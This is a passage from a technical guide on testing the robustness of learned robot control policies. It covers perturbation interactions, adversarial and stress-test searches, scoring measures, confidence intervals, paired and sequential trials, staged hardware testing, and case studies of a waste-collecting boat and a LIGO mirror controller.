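| Layout and lighting | 71.8 | 82.1 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

All 15 pairs did worse than predicted, 12 by more than chance would readily explain. The shortfall was about 3 to 13 points. These interactions are moderate compared with those in the unstable loop, but a tester who relied on the separate results would consistently overestimate this model's performance.

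Whether two perturbations appear to interact depends on how the tester predicts their combined effect. Moving the camera lowers the success rate by 39.8 points, and changing the robot's pose lowers it by 58.0, so adding the losses gives a predicted success rate of zero. The observed 19.1% is below the prediction from multiplication but well above the one from addition. Any claim about an interaction should state how the tester predicted the combined result.

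Fei and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to entangled internal representations, in which the model does not process the perturbed features separately. A simpler possible explanation is that position errors add up. A new background and a moved camera can both make the model's estimate of an object's position less accurate, and a grasp fails once the total error exceeds what the gripper tolerates. Two errors can each be within that limit but exceed it together, regardless of how the model represents the features. Recording the position error at each grasp would help to distinguish the explanations.

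### Ranking the factors from random samples

When many factors vary at once, the tester can work backwards from the successful episodes to find out which parts of a set-up matter most. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real-robot recordings, uses this approach.

Suppose a tester moves a robot's wrist camera by a random distance of up to 4 cm. The policy succeeds in 90% of episodes when the camera moves less than 2 cm and in 30% when it moves farther. Movements under 2 cm make up half of the episodes but account for 75% of the successes. If the camera's position had no effect, they would account for 50%. The more a factor's distribution among successful episodes differs from the distribution the tester sampled, the more that factor matters.

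For settings $\theta$ and an outcome $x$, such as success, Bayes' rule gives this distribution as

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution the tester sampled from. Yang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate $p(\theta \mid x)$ from the recorded episodes. It handles continuous settings, such as distance, together with discrete ones, such as a choice of table texture, and the tester doesn't have to divide the distances into bins.

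The analysis covered two simple tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. For every policy, the successes clustered where the wrist camera was close to its normal position, while the external camera could move farther. The table gives the success rates.

| Change | $\pi_{0.5}$ (%) | $\pi_0$-FAST (%) | $\pi_0$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External camera moved | 85.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
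| Wrist camera moved | 60.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95.0 | 55.0 | 22.5 |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 |

Successes were also most common when objects lay about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because the arm reaches that distance most easily.

The ranking of the cameras depends partly on units. The wrist camera is much closer to the objects than the external one, so moving it by a centimetre changes its image more. The comparison in centimetres is still the useful one for an engineer deciding which camera mount to stiffen.

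Yang and colleagues describe the policies as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%. This holds for $\pi_{0.5}$, but $\pi_0$ succeeded in 70% of episodes in dim light and in none with strong shadows or overexposure.

The same method could reveal interactions if the tester examined two settings together. In the delay example, the policy would succeed at many delays and many hand speeds, but rarely when both were high. The experiments in *RoboLab* cover cameras, objects, lighting and textures, so a tester would have to add delay, friction and motor errors to test control.

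### Random and adversarial perturbations

An average over random conditions can hide a small region where the policy always fails. A worst-case search keeps the policy $\pi$ fixed and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most reduces its expected return:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal D} J(\pi, \delta).$$

The set $\mathcal D$ contains the perturbations that the tester allows, such as every sensor error up to some size $\varepsilon$.

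Adversarial errors can do far more damage than random ones of the same size because they all push the command in the same direction. Suppose a command depends on $d$ sensor readings, and an error in reading $i$ changes the command by $g_i$ times that error. If every error is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the changes partly cancel and their typical total is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$. An adversary chooses each sign to match that of $g_i$, so the total is $\varepsilon\sum|g_i|$. When all the readings matter equally, this is $\sqrt d$ times as much. The ratio is 3.3 for Hopper's 11 readings, and could reach about 416 for the 172,800 values in a colour image of 320 by 180 pixels.

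Robust Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, lets the tester choose between random and adversarial perturbations and set how often the adversary acts. It includes a task in which a second robot arm tries to stop the first from opening a door. In one experiment, the adversary was a large language model. It received a description of the task along with the current state and reward, and returned a false state for the policy to act on.

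They tested this on PPO policies for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The language model's errors, limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, reduced performance more than uniform random noise from the same range, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. The language model may have found particularly harmful errors, or it may just have chosen values near 0.8, whereas uniform noise averages 0.5. Adding a constant error of 0.8 as a third condition would help separate these explanations.

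Other adversaries need more access to the policy. The observation attack in RobustRLlib uses the network's gradients, which show how each reading affects the command, and works only on networks without memory. Chen and colleagues also provide simpler attacks that need no access to the network and either subtract part of the chosen command or rotate a two-dimensional one.

### Searching for likely failures

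Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. Engineers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software, where failures are too rare to find by ordinary random simulation. The tester first defines what counts as a failure and how probable each disturbance $x_t$ is at each step. The search then looks for the sequence that maximises

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t), \quad \text{provided that the episode ends in failure.}$$

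In practice, the search works much like training a policy:

1. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances for an episode.
2. The simulator runs the policy under test with those disturbances.
3. The algorithm receives a higher score for more probable disturbances and a large penalty if the policy doesn't fail. The penalty shrinks as the episode gets closer to failure, which guides the search.
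4. The algorithm adjusts its choices and tries again.

The method needs no access to the policy's network. For the arm that sends 100 relative movements, with independent noise of 1 mm in each and a tolerance of 15 mm, it finds that the most probable failure of a replayed motion is 100 errors of 0.15 mm in the same direction, each of them quite ordinary. A single 15 mm error would also cause a failure but is practically impossible.

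A policy that removes a tenth of its error at each step would correct most of that drift. Its most probable failure comes from a run of errors in one direction that grow as the grasp approaches, with the last reaching 2.85 mm. The search therefore shows when this policy is most vulnerable, but not how often it fails, because many other sequences also lead to failure.

### Implausible failures and missed ones

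Engineers often object that adversarial cases could not happen on a real machine. The objection is strongest for attacks on individual pixels, which get their advantage from matching the sign of every pixel's change to the network's gradients, a coordination that natural sensor noise lacks. Similarly, real gusts of wind aren't timed to hit a robot when it is on one leg. A policy trained or selected to survive such attacks may also become too cautious in ordinary use.

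Random tests easily miss rare failures. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 random episodes have less than a 10% chance of including a failure, and the tester needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A thousand robots that each perform the task 100 times a day would together fail about ten times a day.

Limiting the adversary to conditions that the machine could encounter resolves much of the disagreement. Delay, friction, payload and the timing of a push have measurable ranges, and an adversary restricted to those ranges can still find damaging combinations. Adaptive stress testing goes further by favoring probable disturbances, but it depends on the probabilities the tester supplies. If the tester treats friction and motor strength as independent when both change as a motor warms up, the search will assign a low probability to a common combination.

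A tester can also check each failure with the reference controller, then change the conditions slightly to see how narrow the failure is. If the peg-inserting arm fails at every delay from 60 to 90 ms when its payload exceeds 1 kg, an engineer should expect to see the problem on a real arm. A failure that occurs only for one exact sequence of 500 noise values is very unlikely to recur under random noise.

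Worst-case scores are harder to compare than averages because they depend on how well the search worked. An adversary trained against one policy may miss the weaknesses of another, so the tester should search separately for each policy with the same number of simulated episodes. Even then, a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

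## Scoring the results and choosing the number of trials

A delay test produces a success rate for each policy at each severity. Testers usually reduce these rates to one number per policy to compare them, and the choice of summary measure can determine which policy appears more robust. The rates are also uncertain because robot tests often have only 10 or 20 trials per condition.

### Six measures that disagree

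The table gives invented results for two peg-insertion policies, one fast and one cautious, with 100 episodes at each delay.

| Added delay | Fast policy (%) | Cautious policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 70 |
| 20 ms | 90 | 68 |
| 40 ms | 74 | 64 |
| 60 ms | 42 | 56 |
| 80 ms | 10 | 40 |

Six common measures rank the policies differently:

| Measure | Calculation | Fast | Cautious | Better policy |
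|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Success at 40 ms | 74% | 64% | Fast |
| Drop | Nominal success minus success at 40 ms | 22 points | 6 points | Cautious |
| Retention | Success at 40 ms divided by nominal success | 77% | 91% | Cautious |
| Area under the severity curve | Average height of the curve from 0 to 80 ms | 65% | 61% | Fast |
| Threshold | Delay at which success falls below 50% | 55 ms | 68 ms | Cautious |
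| Worst case | Lowest success at any tested delay | 10% | 40% | Cautious |

The cautious policy scores better on four of the six measures, but an engineer whose machine never adds more than 40 ms of delay should choose the fast one, which succeeds more often at every delay up to that point. Drop and retention measure how much performance a policy loses rather than how well it works, so a policy that always fails has a drop of zero.

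The area depends on the longest delay tested, and the threshold depends on the success rate required. If the test ended at 40 ms, the area would be 88% for the fast policy and 68% for the cautious one. If the required success rate is 80%, the fast policy meets it until 33 ms, while the cautious one is below it even at the shortest delay. A tester with logs from the machine can make the score less arbitrary by weighting the success rate at each delay by how often that delay occurs, which estimates the success rate in service.

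### When ratios mislead

Retention doesn't work as a score when rewards can be negative. On Pusher, a simulated task in which an arm pushes an object to a goal, Chen and colleagues list a return of −146.2 for a random policy and −24.0 for a trained one. If a perturbation lowered the trained policy's return to −48, its retention would be $-48/-24 = 200\%$ even though it performed worse.

They avoid this by placing every return $\bar R$ on a scale between two fixed references for the task:

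$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

With the random and trained policies as references, the return of −48 becomes a score of 80. Scores are comparable only if all policies are scored against the same references.

Even when all returns are positive, the zero point of the scale may be arbitrary. A policy whose return falls from 500 to 250 retains 50% of its score. If the designers add a bonus of 1,000 points to every episode, the same behaviour scores 1,500 and 1,250, and retention rises to 83%.

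A low nominal score causes a different problem, because one extra success can change retention a lot. A policy that succeeds in 4 of 100 nominal episodes and 5 of 100 perturbed ones has a retention of 125%. Ratios are uncertain even at moderate success rates. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives the example of a policy whose success rate falls from 50% to 30%, with 40 trials in each condition. Retention is 60%, but its 95% interval runs from 34% to 106%, so the data are consistent with the perturbation having no effect. The discrimination measure $D$ subtracts one retention from another, so it has the same weaknesses.

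### How far off a success rate can be

A policy that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has an observed success rate of 90%, but its true rate over an unlimited number of trials may be quite different. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. For pass/fail results, the Wilson interval works well even with few trials. With $n$ trials, an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

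$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 18 successes in 20 trials, this gives about 70% to 97%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) instead uses a Bayesian method, which assumes all success rates are equally likely before the test and then updates them with the results. The range for this example is almost the same.

A policy that succeeds in every trial may still have a nonzero failure rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate after 10 successes in 10 trials. Even 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate near 1%, because a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

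Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that estimating a rate near 50% takes 21 trials for a margin of 20 points either way, 93 for 10 points and 381 for 5. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition and give no intervals. In *RoboLab*, Yang and colleagues ran 10 episodes per task and so relied on totals over many tasks. They recommend at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

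A tester with many perturbations can start by ranking them roughly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 40 trials per perturbation for the ranking, and 101 trials each in the perturbed and nominal conditions before claiming that a particular perturbation does harm. The larger test should use new episodes, because the worst of several noisy scores is probably low partly by chance, and reusing its episodes would exaggerate the harm.

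To compare two policies, the tester should calculate an interval for the difference between their success rates, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one policy is better. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), one policy removed the lid from a dish in 20 of 30 trials and another in 10 of 30. Their intervals, 49% to 81% and 19% to 51%, overlap slightly, but if the policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

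With many comparisons, some will look convincing by chance. Testing twelve policies under seven perturbations gives 84 intervals, and at 95% confidence about four will miss the true value. A simple remedy is to divide the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. For an overall error rate of 5% across ten comparisons, each comparison uses 0.5%.

All these calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that real trials can share a set-up, an operator or a long period of continuous operation. If a camera is slightly out of place for a whole afternoon, 50 trials from that afternoon contain less information than 50 trials spread over ten days.

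### Variation between training seeds

A training seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights. Changing only the seed gives a different policy. Suppose an engineer trains five policies by the same method with different seeds, tests each in 100 episodes, and gets success rates of 92%, 88%, 90%, 45% and 85%.

The five policies average 80%. Pooling all 500 episodes gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 83%, which describes the average performance of these five policies but not what to expect from a sixth. Treating each policy's rate as one data point gives an interval of about 56% to 100%, which is wider because one of the five training runs went badly.

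With $S$ training seeds and $E$ episodes per seed, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S\,E},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$ is the variance between trained policies and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ the variance between episodes of one policy. More episodes reduce only the second term. In this example nearly all the uncertainty comes from the seeds, so a thousand episodes per policy would hardly help. A buyer who will install one finished policy can ignore the seeds and test that policy thoroughly, whereas a researcher comparing training methods needs several seeds for each.

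Chen and colleagues average the 20 episodes from each training seed before calculating intervals for their robust methods. They then bootstrap the seeds by drawing from them at random with replacement, recalculating the result, and repeating this 10,000 times. The spread of these results gives the interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends reporting the lowest and highest results as a range instead of an interval when there are only three seeds.

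Changing the random seed can even reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026) repeated a self-training method for language models with three seeds and tested the results on the same 175 problems. With one seed, the model solved 20 problems it had previously failed and failed 11 it had previously solved, a net gain of 9. With the other two, it gained 19 and 18 problems but lost 29 and 24, for net losses of 10 and 6.

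*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, cited in *Physical AI*, recommends measures such as the interquartile mean when there are few runs. The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so it is less sensitive to one odd run than an ordinary mean. In a robustness test, though, the discarded low scores may be the failures the tester is looking for, so the report should also show them.

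### Using the same starting states

If two policies start from different random states, one may score higher because its states were easier. Running both from the same starting states, with the same noise, removes much of this luck.

Suppose an old and a new policy each attempt the same 100 insertions, and succeed in 70 and 80.

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeds | 68 | 2 |
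| Old policy fails | 12 | 18 |

If the tester ignores the pairing, the 10-point improvement has a margin of 12 points either way, so it could be due to chance. With the pairing, only the 14 insertions on which the policies disagree matter. Let $n_{01}$ be the number that only the new policy completes, $n_{10}$ the number that only the old one completes, and $N$ the number of pairs. The improvement and its approximate standard error are

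$$\Delta = \frac{n_{01}-n_{10}}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{n_{01}+n_{10}-\frac{(n_{01}-n_{10})^2}{N}}.$$

The standard error is 3.6 points, which gives an interval of about 3 to 17 points. McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) applies this method to a robot system with several added components, using five matched episodes on each of 20 tasks. The complete system succeeded 28 percentage points more often than the original, a clear improvement. Most components made smaller differences with wide intervals, so the paper treats those results only as supporting evidence.

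The number of trials that pairing saves depends on how often the policies disagree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that, without pairing, a tester needs 93 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. If the policies disagree on 30% of the starting states, 57 pairs are enough, but if they disagree on half, pairing saves nothing.

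In simulation, the noise needs its own random-number generator. If the policy draws from the same generator, two policies can receive different noise even with the same seed. On hardware, the tester can use a saved camera image to return objects to their starting positions. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports 2,518 trials of seven policies on real arms, but drew the starting states separately for each policy, so the results don't support a paired comparison. Pairing is equally useful for measuring how much a perturbation lowers one policy's performance. The policy attempts each starting state both with and without the perturbation.

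### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If one policy is much better, fewer than 50 trials of each may be enough. But a tester who runs an ordinary statistical test after every few trials and stops when it shows a difference will find false differences too often. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally good policies would appear to differ in about 19% of experiments.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test for pass/fail results. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and a limit on the chance of a false finding over the whole experiment. The software then calculates, before the trials begin, which combinations of successes justify stopping while keeping that chance below the limit.

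On a towel-folding task with a real robot, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. In a robustness test on another task, changing the towel and mug reduced one policy's success from 80% to 28%, and STEP needed only 8 trials in each condition to confirm the drop. But 100 trials in each condition were not enough to confirm a smaller drop, from 68% to 59%, when distracting objects appeared more often. The researchers estimate that confirming a difference of this size requires a limit of about 500 trials.

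A newer test, N-SCORE, can also use partial credit, such as the fraction of a task's steps that the robot completes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a running total of evidence that starts at $X_0 = 1$. After the $n$th trial of each policy, with scores $r_{1,n}$ for the new policy and $r_{0,n}$ for the old one, it becomes

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big].$$

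The scores and $\xi_n$ all lie between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$ sets how strongly trial $n$ counts. Its value depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, $X$ does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop when $X$ reaches 20 and conclude, at the 5% level, that the new policy is better. With $\xi = 0.5$, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.5 each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such trials in a row are enough ($1.5^8 \approx 26$).

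The researchers applied several tests to existing results from ten tasks, comparing a pretrained, fine-tuned policy with one trained from scratch. WSR is an older sequential method. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies, including all the trials for any task where a test reached no decision.

| Test | Score used | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | Either | 2,000 | 500 |
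| STEP | Pass/fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE | Pass/fail | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR | Partial credit | 604 | 260 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE saved 70% of the simulated trials and 43% of the real ones. WSR did about as well, so most of this saving came from partial credit and early stopping rather than the new method. N-SCORE had a larger advantage on a simulated pole-balancing task with continuous rewards, where it needed 267 trials per policy, compared with 677 for WSR.

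With partial credit, a policy that reliably gets halfway through a task can score higher than one that finishes it occasionally, although an owner who needs finished work might prefer the second. The tester should therefore choose the scoring rule before the trials begin. A sequential test, which can stop early, doesn't directly show how large the difference between policies is. An ordinary Wilson interval is no longer valid after early stopping, so the tester needs a confidence sequence, a wider interval that allows for repeated checks.

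### Success without damage

A robot can complete its task and still strain its joints, crush an object or hit a bystander. Chen and colleagues ran the drawer test from RobustRLlib on two policies under 14 physical conditions, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition. Both policies succeeded, meaning they opened the drawer by more than 30 cm, in 99.6% of episodes. The policy trained with a cost penalty stayed within the joint-limit budget, a total cost of 20 per episode, in 84% of episodes. The other policy exceeded the budget in every episode.

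The policy trained with the penalty succeeds and stays within the budget in about 84% of episodes, while the other policy never does both. This comparison somewhat favours the first policy, because its training used the same cost function and budget as the test. It also doesn't show how far an episode exceeded the budget. Recording peak joint load and contact force, which neither policy trained on, would show whether the other policy strained the joints slightly or dangerously.

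In simulation, a second measure can also expose false successes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes grasps in which the simulated object sinks into the hand and gets stuck. The object cannot fall, so the success rate goes up, although no real hand could hold it that way. Measuring how deeply the object and hand overlap would reveal these cases.

### Choosing a checkpoint and reporting an average

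Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and often keep the best one. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70% under a perturbation, and the tester runs each for 50 episodes. The best score will typically be about 80% by luck alone, so reporting it would overstate that checkpoint's success rate by about ten percentage points.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by testing the final checkpoint of each method, except for one method that has its own selection rule. Another solution is to split the test conditions in advance. *ItColBERT* (2026), which presents a text-search model, chose checkpoints using half of the test queries and judged the results on the other half. Someone testing a robot can split starting states and noise draws the same way. But if the final test is supposed to use an unfamiliar perturbation, it needs a kind that played no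 part in the selection. New draws of the same perturbation aren't enough, because the developer has already selected for it.

The same bias arises when researchers choose which tests to report. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay on robot benchmarks, warns that with so many benchmarks available, it is easy to pick the ones on which a model does best. Listing the perturbations before testing and reporting the results for all of them prevents this.

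An average can hide a severe weakness even in a complete set of results. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to insert a battery into a computer mouse in simulation. At the highest severities tested, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the images were blurred, an average of 64%.

The average also depends on how many variants of each perturbation the tester includes. With 20 lighting variants and two friction variants, a plain average mostly measures tolerance to lighting. Chen and colleagues first average the variants of each factor, then the factors within each task, and finally the tasks, so a factor doesn't gain weight by having more variants. An engineer can instead weight the conditions by how often they will occur in use, and report the lowest score next to the average.

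## Testing on the physical machine and checking the simulator's predictions

Hardware tests come late because a failed attempt can break something and a simulator can run thousands of attempts in the time a robot needs for a few dozen. A sensible order is to measure the machine, test in simulation with the measured values, use software to inject mild faults on the machine, and only then change its real load and surfaces. Comparing the hardware results with the simulated ones also shows how far to trust the simulator.

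### Four stages and their stop rules

To measure command delay, the tester first records the sensors while the machine stands still to find their noise. The tester then sends a small step command to one joint and records how long the joint takes to move by more than that noise. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the average delay and its spread.

For friction, the tester moves a joint slowly through the same angle in both directions. Gravity pulls the same way each time, but friction reverses, so

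$$F = \frac{\tau_{\text{up}} - \tau_{\text{down}}}{2},$$

where both values are the motor's upward torque. If the joint needs 9 Nm on the way up and 4 Nm on the way down, friction is 2.5 Nm and gravity accounts for the other 6.5 Nm.

| Stage | What the tester does | When to stop | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Moves one joint or motor at a time, slowly | A reading leaves its expected range | Low speed and torque limits, empty workspace |
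| Simulate | Raises each perturbation until the policy fails | The failure threshold is clear | None needed |
| Inject faults by software | Starts at about a quarter of the severity that caused failure in simulation | A force, temperature or position limit is exceeded, or the policy fails where simulation predicted success | Emergency stop, independent limits, cheap or padded parts |
| Change load and surface | Adds weight or lowers friction in small steps | As above, or an unexpected slip or drop | Tether or net, mats, people out of reach |

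The test software should add each fault to a command before the command passes through the machine's safety limits, so that an error in the test can't send the machine a dangerous command. An unexpected failure should end the whole series of tests, because the simulator is probably inaccurate in some way the tester hasn't measured. Attempts that end in a protective stop should count as failures, because excluding them would make the success rate look better as the stops become stricter.

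Cutting power works as an emergency stop for an arm whose brakes hold its joints, but it makes a two-legged robot fall, so that robot needs an overhead tether. The tether should hang slack during the attempt, because a taut one helps the robot balance.

### A boat with the same goals in simulation and on the water

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) followed most of this sequence with a boat that collects floating waste. The boat, a 36 kg catamaran with a thruster on each hull, catches a bottle by steering over it. A small neural network trained in simulation controls the thrusters.

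The researchers measured the thrusters by holding the boat still and recording the force at fixed commands. They also probed the signal between the boat's microcontroller and its motors, and found that the manufacturer's software limited how fast a command could change, so that going from full reverse to full forward took up to two seconds. They added this rate limiter to their simulators and trained the main policy with it.

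After training, the researchers moved the policy to a second simulator with independently written physics, to catch behaviour that depended on quirks of the first. They then ran matched tests in the second simulator and with the real boat on the water. Because real bottles drift, software supplied the target positions in both settings, including the kind of errors a camera would make. The boat attempted the same 15 goals under each of 14 conditions, for a total of 210 attempts per setting. An attempt succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the goal on its first approach.

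Each pair of figures below gives the simulated result first, then the field result. Effort is the total thruster command per metre of distance to the goal, and extra turning is rotation beyond what the boat needed to face the goal.

| Condition | Goals reached (of 15) | Effort | Extra turning (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 15 / 15 | 32.5 / 32.9 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Boat's position reported 100 ms late | 15 / 15 | 31.3 / 32.9 | 0.31 / 0.21 |
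| Policy trained without the rate limiter | 14 / 11 | 58.5 / 64.4 | 2.22 / 2.15 |
| The same policy, with late position | 10 / 9 | 60.4 / 64.0 | 2.31 / 2.06 |
| Right thruster command cut by 10% | 15 / 15 | 34.6 / 34.8 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| Cut by 30% | 15 / 15 | 40.6 / 40.2 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Cut by 50% | 15 / 14 | 52.2 / 53.1 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Payload, 10 cm off centre | 15 / 15 | 35.6 / 41.0 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
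| Payload, 20 cm off centre | 15 / 15 | 39.1 / 42.1 | 0.34 / 0.25 |
| Target noise, 5 pixels | 15 / 15 | 32.8 / 34.0 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| Target noise, 25 pixels | 15 / 15 | 32.7 / 35.1 | 0.38 / 0.29 |
| Target noise, 50 pixels | 15 / 15 | 32.5 / 33.6 | 0.50 / 0.36 |
| Moderate combination | 15 / 15 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Strong combination | 15 / 15 | 57.1 / 54.9 | 1.04 / 0.63 |

(The paper describes the middle thruster condition as a 30% cut but labels it 20% in its results.)

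Leaving the rate limiter out of training did the most damage, both in the second simulator and on the water. To test this, the researchers trained an otherwise identical policy on thrusters that responded immediately. That policy's turns started late and overshot, its corrections came late, and the boat swung from side to side. Extra turning rose from about 10° to more than 120°. Both test settings included the limiter, so the second simulator predicted the problem before the boat reached the water. This was possible only because someone had measured the limiter. A learned walking policy that nearly stopped moving on the springy quadruped had also been trained without realistic motor dynamics.

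Most other perturbations increase effort rather than reduce success. In 100 ms, a boat moving at half a metre a second travels 5 cm, well within the 15 cm tolerance. The 50-pixel noise was about five times the detection errors in the field, but the software drew a new value twice a second, and a given pixel error corresponds to a smaller distance as the boat approaches. A tilted camera would produce a persistent error, which none of the 14 conditions included.

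The payload conditions matched less closely. The field payload weighed 5.2 kg, and hanging it 10 cm off centre would move the boat's centre of mass by only about 1.3 cm, whereas the simulation appears to have moved it by 10 cm. The real boat still needed more effort, probably because the payload added more drag than the simulator assumed. Halving a thruster's command also doesn't halve its force, because thrust isn't proportional to command. With the command halved, the boat missed only once, when the weakened thruster could not push backwards hard enough for a sharp turn.

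With 15 attempts per condition, a policy that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate as low as 80%, and chance could explain the difference between 14 and 11 successes. The changes in effort and turning are much clearer evidence. Batista and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the average difference over matched experiments, but every gap they report equals the difference between the simulated and real averages. A goal missed only in simulation could therefore cancel one missed only on the water in the reported gap.

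In the last stage, the boat used its own camera to find 40 real bottles in five runs. It caught 35 without help, and an operator took over by remote control for the other five, mostly after wind had carried them out of the search area. The failures came from the software that chose which bottle to pursue, and the 14 conditions had not tested that software.

### Tests before a learned controller ran at LIGO

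The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors 4 km apart. Ground vibration tilts the mirrors, and a controller corrects the tilt, but its corrections add noise that can hide the waves. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to replace the controller for the most difficult tilting motion. Pressure from the laser makes this motion unstable, and its frequency drifts as the mirrors warm up.

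The researchers tested the network in simulation under the conditions below before using it on the observatory. A count is the control system's arbitrary unit of signal.

| Perturbation | Test range | Range in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic noise | 1 to 10 times nominal | 1 to 5 times |
| Frequency of the unstable motion (its pole) | ±20% | ±20% |
| Frequencies of the other poles | ±20% | Fixed |
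| Sudden steps and impulses | Up to 100 counts | None |
| Short bursts of oscillation at 3 to 30 Hz | Up to 100 counts | None |
| Delay | Up to 50 control steps | None |

At 256 control steps per second, a 50-step delay lasts 195 ms, while the delay in the real control system is about 1 ms. The older, hand-designed controller had a phase margin of 15° to 20°, which a delay of roughly 20 ms would eliminate near the unstable frequency of 2.3 Hz. The longest delays were therefore probably meant to show how the network fails, not to represent conditions it had to withstand.

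Buchli and colleagues had numerical design goals, including a mirror error below 250 nanoradians, but they report no pass threshold for the robustness tests. They accepted a network after examining its reward, the strength of its control signal between 10 and 30 Hz, and plots of its errors and commands at each frequency. They rejected some conventional controllers with similar predicted performance, partly for reacting too aggressively to disturbances. The network reacted much more gently to a simulated burst near the unstable frequency.

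The hardware tests began on a smaller prototype at Caltech. On the observatory, the network's output had a fixed limit, and the old controller ran before and after each trial. If a trial had disturbed the mirrors too strongly, restoring normal operation would have taken 30 to 90 minutes.

In the trial of 5 December 2024, the network reduced control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of about 30. The mirror error rose from about 28 to 83 nanoradians, still well within the limit. The trials lasted more than an hour in total, all under normal seismic activity, so the evidence that the network tolerates ten times the usual noise comes only from simulation. In the trials, the network's output was also less steady over time than the old controller's, though its average noise level did not show this.

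### Three ways to compare a simulator with reality

A tester can check a simulator by running the same policies under matched conditions in both settings. The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line. It doesn't require the scores to be equal. To check the ranking as well, *SimFoundry* (2026) uses the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For $N$ policies with real scores $R_i$ and simulated scores $S_i$, it is

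$$\text{MMRV} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{j\,:\,\text{order of } i,j \text{ differs}} |R_i - R_j|,$$

where a policy with no ranking errors contributes zero. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little, while ranking a bad policy above a good one costs a lot. The table shows three invented simulators tested on policies whose real success rates are 80%, 75% and 30%.

| Simulated success rates (%) | Correlation $r$ | MMRV (points) | Average error (points) |
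|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 55, 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 20 |
| 75, 80, 30 | 0.98 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 80, 30, 75 | −0.34 | 30 | 30 |

The simulator in the first row always identifies the better policy, but its estimate of how often the robot will fail is badly wrong. *DREAM* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern. On two real tasks, its reconstructed simulations ranked three kinds of policy correctly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but success rates in simulation were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the robot.

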